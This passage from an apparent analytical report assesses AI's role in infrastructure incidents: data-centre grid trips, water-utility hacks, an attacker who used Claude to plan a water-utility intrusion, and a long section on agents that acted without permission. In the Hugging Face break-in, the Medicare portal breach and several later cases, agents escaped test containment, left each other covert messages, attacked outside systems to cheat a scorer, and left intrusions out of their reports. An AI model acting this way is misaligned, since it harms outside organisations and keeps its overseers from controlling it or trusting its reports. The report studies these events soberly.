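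Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early. Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs data-centre power systems at AWS, gives a somewhat different diagnosis in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), written in a personal capacity. He argues that no individual setting was wrong, but that nobody had coordinated the settings with how the grid retries a failed line. Companies had also copied the same designs from site to site, so their buildings all reacted together. His explanation fits the 2024 loss especially well, since the counting scheme accounts for most of it.

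Regulators have started to act. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes a 4 May alert that required grid companies to take seven actions. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of 2026. The most relevant rules would require data centres to stay connected through brief dips, but PJM does not expect them until 2027.

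### What nobody has counted

A learned model does not appear to have been the main cause of any publicly documented power or water outage. How reassuring this is depends on how many such models are running and what they control. RAND Europe is working on this with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The project description says there is "limited visibility" of where infrastructure operators use AI, how much they depend on it and whether they could recover if it failed.

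The project will produce a framework for monitoring how far a sector is exposed to AI, what could make that AI fragile, and how well operators have prepared. It concentrates on energy and water, with some analysis of food and telecommunications. Until somebody collects this information, an engineer who investigates a small outage may not know that a model was running. A national blackout, by contrast, would almost certainly lead to an official inquiry, so the lack of known cases is better evidence against large AI failures than against small ones.

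Gartner nevertheless predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. In its February 2026 announcement, Gartner gives no probability and cites no past case. It also does not specify how long the shutdown must last or how much of the country it must affect, so people could disagree about whether the prediction had come true. Gartner sells advice on such risks and refers readers to a fuller report for its clients.

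The prediction deserves little weight as a forecast, particularly since utilities still seem reluctant to give AI direct control of their equipment. The mechanism is more credible than the date, because thousands of devices with similar settings have already disconnected almost at once at data centres in Virginia, and a faulty model shared by many utilities could fail in the same way. Gartner advises operators to keep a secure manual override, test changes on a detailed simulation of the system, and be able to reverse them quickly, which is sensible whether or not the prediction comes true.

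## Attackers who use AI against infrastructure

The Amazon and Waymo cases involved AI that failed while people were trying to use it well, but attackers misuse AI that works. We need to know what attackers could already do without AI before we can judge how much it adds to their attacks.

### What weak passwords already allowed

In November 2023, a controller at a pumping station outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, displayed the message "You have been hacked". The station supplies water to two townships. According to Hammer's blog post *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, which collects official findings, the controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. The operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make in the United States, including at least 34 in water and wastewater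 systems, and blamed a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

In January 2024, attackers guessed the password for a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. Researchers have linked the group responsible, the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, to a Russian military hacking unit called Sandworm.

Both events are level 2 because intruders got in but customers did not lose water. The attackers probably did not use AI in either event, since nobody has reported it and neither attack needed it.

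The attackers had many similar targets to choose from. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic cybersecurity requirements. The country has about 50,000 community water systems, and most are too small to have an IT department. Yet Hammer finds no cyberattack that has blacked out the US grid or sent contaminated water to an American tap. The best-known attacks that did cut power were in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, years before chatbots could help attackers. Russian operators opened circuit breakers remotely, and about 230,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, which puts the attacks at level 3.

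### From the office network to the machinery

If so many utilities were easy to enter, something else must have kept the damage small. Part of the explanation is that an attacker who starts in a utility's office network has to get through about six stages:

1. Enter the office network, often with a stolen or guessed password.
2. Explore it and gain the privileges of an administrator.
3. Find the systems that connect the office to the OT.
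4. Enter the OT.
5. Work out what the equipment does, such as which of several thousand numbers sets the chlorine dose.
6. Send commands that do harm before the operators notice and take over by hand.

An attacker can skip the first three stages when a controller is exposed to the internet, as happened at Aliquippa. The last two still require engineering knowledge that most hackers lack. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that this lack of knowledge has limited physical attacks and that AI models could now supply the missing knowledge.

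| Stage | Has AI helped a real attacker? |
|---|---|
| Entering an office network | Yes, in several intrusions |
| Exploring it and gaining privileges | Yes, in several intrusions |
| Finding the link to the OT | Yes, at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico |
| Entering the OT | An attempt failed at Monterrey; US agencies say attackers have used AI-written scripts on exposed controllers |
| Understanding the equipment | Probably, at least for background research |
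| Causing physical harm | No confirmed case |

AI could increase physical harm even if it never helps with the last stages of an attack. As an invented example, suppose that one office intrusion in ten reaches the OT, and one in ten of those interrupts a service. A hundred intrusions would cause one interruption on average. If AI let the same attackers carry out 500 intrusions, they would cause five, even if people did all the work inside the OT. An investigator who examined only the final commands could miss AI's role in those five. If AI also doubled the attackers' success rate inside the OT, the number of interruptions would rise to ten.

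### The Monterrey water utility

The best-documented case began as ordinary data theft. In December 2025, an unknown attacker began stealing government data and civilian records in a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign in late February 2026. One of the victims was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, and Gambit asked the OT security company Dragos to help analyse that intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 items, most of them malicious AI-written scripts.

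The attacker used two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write, test and repair the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and write it up in Spanish. Claude's main program was 17,000 lines long. Dragos found nothing new in its techniques, most of which are publicly documented, but concluded that Claude had done days or weeks of development in hours.

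In January the attacker entered the utility's office network and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that linked the office to industrial systems, rated it a valuable target and recommended a way to try to break in. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* emphasises that the attacker had not asked for industrial targets. Two automated rounds of password guessing failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system.

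Claude therefore supplied knowledge at the third stage that this attacker seems to have lacked, and a password stopped the attack at the fourth. If the utility had kept a factory password, Claude's guesses might well have worked. The case offers no evidence on whether Claude could then have helped the attacker harm the water supply.

The intrusion was level 2, with AI as a contributing cause. A skilled hacker could have stolen the same data, though probably more slowly and from fewer places at once. The attempted attack on the OT was only a hazard, but AI played a larger part in it, because the attacker might never have noticed the server without Claude's recommendation.

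Dragos, which sells monitoring for operational technology (OT), concluded that utilities need more OT monitoring. It also wrote that public discussion had sometimes amplified "fear and hype" about autonomous attacks on infrastructure, that it was not seeing such attacks in OT, and that current models offered no new OT-specific capabilities. Those statements deserve more weight than its call for monitoring because they go against its commercial interest.

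### Attacks that AI mostly ran itself

In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work against about 30 targets, making thousands of requests, sometimes several per second.

Hammer sums up the main criticism, which is that this is one company's account of its own product, and Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that outsiders could check. Nobody independent has confirmed the account. The percentage is also hard to interpret. If a person chooses the targets and decides what to steal while a model types 9,000 commands, the model has done nearly all the work as measured by commands but made few of the important decisions. Anthropic did admit that Claude sometimes invented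 credentials, and this embarrassing detail makes the rest of the account a little more believable.

Later evidence makes this kind of attack more plausible, though it doesn't confirm the GTG-1002 campaign. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a server that attackers had left exposed. It held AI agents that, with no human involved, compared web software before and after security updates, worked out what flaw each update had fixed, and attacked sites that had not installed the update. The attackers seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

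On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a freely available AI agent that carries out break-ins. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that attackers had used it since August against many sectors, including energy and health care, and that in some intrusions they gained privileged access in under three hours. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) cites the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, which counted 1,506 servers running ARTEX on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November. The count covers servers, not attacks, so it may include some that belong to legitimate testers.

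Attackers were using these agents, whereas no attacker directed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The FBI described stolen data and access to other companies' systems, but no physical effects. Google's analysts also found that the intrusions worked the same way as before, and that the tools were faster but less stealthy. AI also produces many supposed attack programs that do not work. After the makers of PHP, a language that many websites run on, fixed two flaws in October, people posted hundreds of these programs, and defenders had to check each one.

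Dragos' earlier statement that it was not seeing autonomous attacks is therefore out of date for office networks, but none of these reports contradicts it for operational technology.

### The Siemens advisory of August 2026

The most authoritative claim about AI and operational technology (OT) comes from *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published on 19 August 2026 by five US agencies: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that opens valves or runs pumps.

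The agencies say that attackers have used AI to write scripts that can read and change data in Siemens controllers and that look like legitimate monitoring software. The attackers search for controllers exposed to the internet and get into some of them because the owners never set a proper password. The agencies add that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools.

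The agencies report no damage in their advisory. They say that unauthorised access "could" cause accidents, break equipment and interrupt services, and they assess that the attackers are probably exploring their targets, testing their tools and preparing for later disruption. The line "This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat" fairly describes those preparations, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that plants were already failing. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* went further and announced attacks at an "unprecedented scale" in its headline, though the advisory gives no number of victims. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* is closer to the advisory, describing reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks.

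The agencies also do not name a group or country. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026) notes that the warning resembles earlier ones about Iranian-affiliated hackers, who had targeted controllers from Rockwell Automation and later from Schneider Electric and Siemens.

The agencies also don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have recovered conversations with a model, received a tip from an AI company, or inferred it from the style of the code, though style would be much weaker evidence than the other two. Even good proof that AI wrote the scripts would not settle the but-for test, because they relied on free software that could already communicate with Siemens controllers, and a competent programmer could probably have written something similar. The access was level 2. AI's role is unknown, but "contributing"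 seems more likely than "present without effect", because the agencies say that AI reduced the time and skill needed.

### Minnesota and the French supermarkets

Two attacks in 2026 caused physical disruption. On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that Braham's treatment plant stopped and that the city asked residents to minimise water use until the plant restarted. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* puts the outage at nearly two hours, with no physical damage, although it gives the date as 13 July. Plymouth had trouble communicating with two water towers and several pumping stations, and Maple Plain declared a local emergency. Staff in both cities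 kept the water running by hand.

State officials had not determined who was responsible when they described the attack. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that the security company Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers, the Iranian group behind the Aliquippa attack, because of the timing and the choice of small utilities. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* later described a wider campaign that officials suspected had Iranian backing.

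None of these accounts mentions AI. The Siemens advisory came out three weeks later, but the agencies do not mention Minnesota. Tenable says CyberAv3ngers usually succeeds against small utilities that expose their controllers or rely on consumer software for remote access. The group was already succeeding against such utilities in 2023. The Braham outage was level 3. It is unknown whether AI played a role, and it may well not have.

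The French attack did far more damage. On the night of 11 October, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops. The Korea Times' *Hackers heat French supermarket fridges, sparking fires and spoiling food* (2026) reports that the attackers heated refrigerators at about 150 Intermarché stores to 50°C for six hours. The attack started fires, and Intermarché's chief executive estimated national losses at tens of millions of euros. On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the IRGC's cyber command.

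There is some reason to suspect that AI was involved here. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) cites an Israeli incident responder who thought AI was helping Iranian hackers quickly learn how to manipulate industrial refrigeration. Recorded Future tracks a group it calls GreenJuliett, which overlaps with CyberAv3ngers and is probably part of Shahid Kaveh. In October 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to CyberAv3ngers, whose users had asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment and factory passwords. Two years later, Recorded Future found software for managing several AI models on servers that GreenJuliett probably uses, and saw other GreenJuliett servers communicating with servers that host Claude.

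But Recorded Future has not confirmed any specific misuse of Claude, tied GreenJuliett's servers to the French attack, or determined whether AI played a role in it. UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets* reports that specialists thought the attackers had most likely used traditional methods. The attackers could also have had help from research that the security company Claroty published on 9 August, which described flaws in a refrigeration controller from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. Later that month, refrigerators failed at about a dozen US military shops. Danfoss said that the French units had been running outdated firmware.

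The French attack was level 3, if we count refrigeration as a service that the shops depend on. AI's role is unknown.

### What tests can measure

Claroty spent six months researching the Danfoss equipment by hand, or roughly 1,000 hours if one researcher worked full time. It then reproduced that research with AI in 28 minutes for about $6. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because Claroty already knew that there were flaws to find and could recognise a right answer at once. An attacker starting from nothing would have to choose a product, buy or find one to test, and discard the model's mistakes. Even if the research took a hundred times longer than 28 minutes, it would take about two days instead of six months.

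The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on something closer to a whole attack. It uses ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising intrusions, and one of them requires 32 steps to take over a company. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. This is good evidence that a model can carry out the first two stages of an attack in sequence without a human. But the range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Taking over a corporate network also doesn't require knowing how a changed pump setting would affect a real treatment plant.

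Defenders can also use models to find flaws. Hammer describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which seven AI systems examined 54 million lines of code. They found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Finding flaws helps less in OT than in ordinary software because owners install fixes slowly. Danfoss had fixed a flaw that Claroty found in 2025, but French supermarkets were still running old firmware in October 2026.

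### Have AI-assisted attackers caused physical disruption?

No publicly documented case establishes that AI helped an attacker cause physical disruption. In the attacks where AI's help is well documented, such as the one at Monterrey, the attacker never reached the machinery, and nobody has shown that the attackers who did disrupt machinery used AI.

| Case | Severity | AI role |
|---|---|---|
| Aliquippa, 2023 | 2 | Probably absent |
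| Muleshoe, 2024 | 2 | Probably absent |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | 2 | Contributing, on Anthropic's word alone |
| Monterrey, 2026 | 2 | Contributing |
| Minnesota, 2026 | 3 | Unknown |
| Siemens controllers, 2026 | 2 | Unknown, probably contributing |
| French supermarkets, 2026 | 3 | Unknown |

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell defences. Dragos, Claroty and Nozomi Networks sell OT monitoring, and the Siemens advisory lists them as example suppliers, with a disclaimer that this is not an endorsement. SC Media's report on the advisory relies largely on comments from people at security companies, one of whom raised the possibility of exploding pipes. Anthropic has a different interest, since a report of a dangerous attack advertises the power of its model and its own vigilance.

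These companies are worth listening to because few others can see the attacks, and some of their own staff play down AI's importance. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Sabin that geopolitics was driving more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI was, and Markus Mueller of Nozomi said it was difficult to tell how much of the recent probing of industrial equipment was AI-driven. The war with Iran is certainly enough to explain why Iranian hackers became more aggressive in 2026, but it doesn't explain how they learned to use so many kinds of equipment. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) reports that they have expanded from one manufacturer's products to several.

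The lack of proof is also weaker evidence than it seems that attackers did not use AI. A controller may record the commands it receives, but not whether a chatbot helped someone write them. Investigators learned that AI was involved in several of these cases because an attacker left a server exposed or an AI company noticed abuse of its own service. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, especially inexpensive ones from DeepSeek that showed no observable safeguards when users described the work as security testing. Attackers can also run some models on their own servers, where no AI company can monitor their use.

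The French case is the most likely to produce an answer, because the losses were large enough to justify a long investigation and France has already named a suspect. Investigators could ask AI companies to search their records for questions asked about Danfoss controllers in the weeks before the attack. If the companies found any, investigators would still have to determine whether the questions came from the attackers or from maintenance engineers.

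## AI agents that entered real systems without permission

The hackers at Monterrey and in the French supermarkets chose their victims, and AI at most helped them. In several other intrusions in 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems, or tried to, without being asked to, while working on other tasks from their developers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, quoted by Common Dreams, said of the largest case, "The AI itself was the attacker."

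*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that security reports normally assume a malicious attacker and a harmed operator. That assumption fails here because the company running the agent did not intend to break in, and the cause may lie in how it trained or tested the model. Good passwords still protect the victim, but the threat of arrest does not deter these break-ins.

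The victim of an intrusion may not be able to tell whether an AI agent acted on its own or a person directed it to attack. Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that logged into a company's network, altered personal data and reached invoices. Spain's data protection authority attributed the breach to an agent acting on its own, but it relied on the company's first notification and also discussed the case as an example of AI-supported attacks. Until someone establishes who launched the agent and why, the case could be ordinary misuse.

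### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, in which an agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards in its public products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

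1. In May and June, while OpenAI was training new models, agents found ways to leave one another messages on a shared internal system and to reach the internet. One team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a later security incident did not know how much it mattered.
2. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the shared system. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and then resumed testing.
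3. By 8 July agents that were stuck on hard tasks had set up a new message board and got back onto the internet.
4. From 11 to 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for material about the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.
5. Agents then took full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. An alert on 19 July led staff to the activity, and a day later they connected it to Hugging Face.

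Hugging Face had already detected, stopped and announced the intrusion. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

The agents attacked Hugging Face only to raise their scores on a set of 898 tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of those tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to cheat, but many of them predicted that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the right answer, and the attack did not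 improve their scores.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The most common purpose in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they relied on data it supplied and covered only one week. The agreed scope excluded the extent of the security damage and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so the report is good evidence about what the agents did but weaker evidence about how easily OpenAI could have stopped them.

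OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one training run that helped produce the main model involved, and that training had reinforced it. Developers reward a model when its answer passes an automatic check, so a cheat that passes earns the same reward as honest work. Better containment would have kept these agents inside the test environment, but it would not have changed what they tried to do.

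An agent can enter a real system without meaning harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But some agents recognised that there were limits on what they were allowed to do. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then weighed this against the goal of solving the task. Telling a model to stay within its limits may not help much if it already recognises them and exceeds them anyway.

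The event was level 2, with AI as the main cause. People made mistakes, most obviously by resuming the tests without understanding what had happened in May, but nobody told the agents to leave the test or chose Hugging Face as a target.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, three weeks before that attack, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

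OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. The portal reports statistics, though CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* describes it as the country's "national healthcare database", which suggests a store of medical files.

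OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It took another four weeks to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. At a hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also quotes him as saying the breach was "not super-sophisticated". If so, the case is good evidence that an agent can enter a badly defended system without its owner noticing, but not that it can defeat strong defences.

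The break-in was level 2, and AI was again the main cause. It was one of several such incidents. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the company had alerted more than 100 organisations worldwide by the start of October.

### Government sites and other companies' agents

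Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* describes three milder cases of the same behaviour, all involving US federal agencies. One agent used login details it had found online to collect public data from the Census Bureau. Other agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission to an outside forum. The third case was a failed attempt to hack a civil rights website at the Education Department. OpenAI denied that any of these was a breach.

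The research lab Transluce found the Education Department attempt. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) also report a failed attempt on Library and Archives Canada and aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House, the Department of War and several states. They found no case in which an agent obtained non-public information. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the wider activity to OpenAI. A count of "government sites targeted by AI" would combine failed hacks with cases where agents only ignored a site's terms of use.

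Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during hacking tests, after a misconfiguration left the test environment connected to the open internet. AI is better graded as "contributing" than as the main cause, because Anthropic had set the models a hacking task and the human error that exposed real targets mattered at least as much as anything the models did.

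Meta and Google have also reported attempted breaches by their agents, though CNN mentions these attempts only in passing. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes a separate case from everyday work at Meta. An employee asked an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted a reply without permission. Someone followed its advice, which exposed company and user data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta said that "no user data was mishandled". The exposure was partly due to overreliance on the agent, since a person carried out the harmful step.

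The Wikipedia case comes closest to an interrupted public service. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that, according to the Wikimedia Foundation, OpenAI's agents made unauthorised test edits that readers never saw. The agents also sent the foundation's sites millions of automated queries, which may have contributed to an outage in May, though nobody has confirmed the link.

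| Case, 2026 | What the agents reached | Reported harm | Time to notice | Who confirmed it | Severity; AI role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Live servers, login details, some private data | Private test data copied into a public dataset | Hugging Face: days; OpenAI: eight days | Both companies; METR and Redwood for the agents' behaviour | 2; main cause |
| OpenAI agent at Medicare, June | Statistics portal, including non-public data | None to patients | OpenAI: up to 54 days; Services Australia: only when told | OpenAI and Services Australia | 2; main cause |
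| OpenAI agents on US government sites, summer | Public data only | None found | Unclear; found in later reviews | OpenAI for the Census Bureau and SEC; Transluce for the Education Department | 2 at most; main cause |
| Anthropic's models, disclosed around July | Three organisations' systems | Unauthorised access | Unclear | Anthropic | 2; contributing |
| Google's and Meta's agents | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | The companies, according to CNN | Unknown |
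| Meta's in-house agent, March | Nothing directly; its advice exposed data | Data visible to unauthorised staff | About two hours | Meta | 2; contributing |
| OpenAI agents at Wikimedia | Unpublished edits, millions of queries | Possible part in an outage | Months, if the May link is right | Wikimedia Foundation | 2, or 3 if the link is right; unknown |

### Cases disclosed since October

In mid-October, OpenAI published four more cases from June that its continuing review had found. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, points out that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

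Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) summarises both critical cases. In one, an agent told to look for public information entered an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It kept its access even after the changes were undone, and it left all this out of its report to the evaluators. In the other, an agent took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. A second AI model marking that agent's work did not consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour. Both cases are level 2, with AI as the main cause according to OpenAI.

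In a third case, which drew headlines, an agent spent cryptocurrency tokens from a stranger's wallet without authorisation. Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ* explains that the tokens were on a test network and had no real value. The agent noted that they were worthless and treated this as a reason to go ahead. This reasoning is more worrying than the payment, because it would fail badly if an agent misjudged what something was worth.

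In the newest case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation that training meant to make models resist malicious instructions may have caused the behaviour. The case is a hazard in the OECD's terms because it could have caused harm but harmed nobody. No case disclosed between October and early December appears to involve a power company, a water utility or a weapon.

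### Are these near misses for infrastructure?

Leo Simonovich, who runs industrial cybersecurity at the equipment maker Siemens Energy, thinks infrastructure operators should treat the test escapes as near misses. He argues in POWER that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while operators take months to discover and recover from an attack. He also expects more old software to go unsupported, because suppliers can't afford to fix every version. His employer benefits when utilities spend more on security, but his advice is mostly conventional, and he is right that separate incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to be a fluke.

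None of the cases above shows a publicly released model, with its normal safeguards on, breaking into an outside organisation. Misconfigured tests with the safeguards off may be weak evidence about supervised deployments. OpenAI (2026) claims in a section heading of its technical report that its production guardrails "would have detected" the Hugging Face incident. But the company is judging its own product in hindsight, and detecting an intrusion does not necessarily stop it.

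The Medicare case doesn't fully support either side. The agent lacked the usual safeguards, which fits part of the reply. But it had no hacking task and was doing the sort of research that many offices now give to agents, and the accounts do not describe a misconfigured test. It also wasn't usefully supervised, since OpenAI took weeks to find out what it had done. The reply therefore depends on how well companies will supervise agents in future, and a small utility may well do this worse than OpenAI did.

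The difficulty for Simonovich's argument is that the agent entered a website that publishes statistics, and nothing in the published accounts suggests a route from there to the systems that pay claims, let alone to machinery. A near miss should be an event that a small change could have turned into an accident. The Hugging Face incident meets that standard for the company's own service, because the agents had so much control of live servers that they could have shut them down by mistake. Too much would have had to change for it to count as a near miss for a power station.

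These agents were looking for answers, so they went to places that hold information. An agent with a question about medical spending has a reason to enter a database but not to open a valve. Such agents may be more likely to interrupt a service by sending it too much traffic, as they did to OpenAI's own internal system on 4 July and perhaps to Wikimedia in May. The danger would be different if a utility gave an agent a job inside its OT. Suppose the invented water company told an agent to clear a pressure alarm that it could not clear honestly. An agent that behaved as these did might alter the sensor reading instead, and it would already have access to the pumps.

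Released models have also acted without permission in ordinary use, though without breaking into anything. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-generated entry in its incident monitor, collects developers' reports that the model deleted files and whole databases without consent. If the reports are accurate, the losses are level 2 and AI at least contributed to them. They resemble the deletions by coding agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, and are a better guide than ExploitGym to what might go wrong inside a utility.

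The available figures give only a rough idea of how often agents behave like this. If OpenAI's review covered two billion runs, and each of the 100 affected organisations is counted as one bad run, the rate would be one in 20 million. But counting the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack individually would alone make the rate seven times higher, and many of the runs probably had no internet access and so had little chance to do harm. Even a very low rate produces regular incidents when companies run agents by the billion. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may also have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

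The best evidence so far about supervision comes from a later case in New South Wales. Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if one misuses the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that this had allowed the company to alert the state government to another hack within 48 hours. The agent still got in, but the monitoring made the warning much faster than in the Medicare case, where the operator had waited 83 days.

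## Evidence on AI and biological harm

Claims about AI and biological weapons rest mostly on controlled trials, in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with or without AI; capability tests, in which researchers question a model; and safety thresholds, at which a developer adds protections because a model might be dangerous. They seldom rest on a real event like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, where investigators could establish from logs what the agents had reached.

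Trials, capability tests and threshold decisions are not observations of harm. A trial uses harmless materials under supervision. A capability test can show that a model gives a good answer, but not that the person asking could act on it. A threshold decision shows what a company suspects or can't rule out. For harm to occur, someone would have to intend it, get the materials, succeed in the laboratory and release what they made.

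### Real events and criminal cases

There appears to be no publicly confirmed biological attack or accident to which AI contributed. In September 2026, Volz wrote in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that past examples of biological misuse had generally come from research settings.

There is no mention of AI in two recent prosecutions over biological toxins. In May 2026 India's National Investigation Agency charged three men with planning a mass poisoning for Islamic State. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports the agency's claim that one of them, a doctor, had turned his home into a secret laboratory. His lawyer told The Indian Express that a stranger had lured him into what he thought was an ordinary business, and that investigators had not found the toxin in his possession. In Ohio, federal prosecutors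 charged a man with possessing a toxin after he told a police officer that he was making it, according to News 5 Cleveland's *New details uncovered in deadly biological weapon case*. No attack was reported in either case, so both fall below the severity scale, and AI's role is probably "absent".

ChatGPT appears in two alleged poisonings, neither of which involved a biological weapon. The Independent's *Woman used ChatGPT to research deadly drugs before trying to poison husband* reports that police in North Carolina accused a woman of putting prescription drugs in her husband's drink after asking ChatGPT about lethal combinations. Prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026 for lack of evidence, and the husband has since sued OpenAI. In Wisconsin, according to a blog post, Instapundit's *COVID scientist accused of using ChatGPT in alleged poisoning plot against rival*, a criminal complaint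 alleges that a scientist asked ChatGPT what amounts of two laboratory chemicals were harmful and then contaminated a colleague's water bottle. He handled toxic chemicals at work and could presumably have looked the amounts up. Both cases are level 2 at most, by the standard applied to the injuries in the Spokane bus crash, and AI's role in both is unknown.

### Five research projects that used Claude

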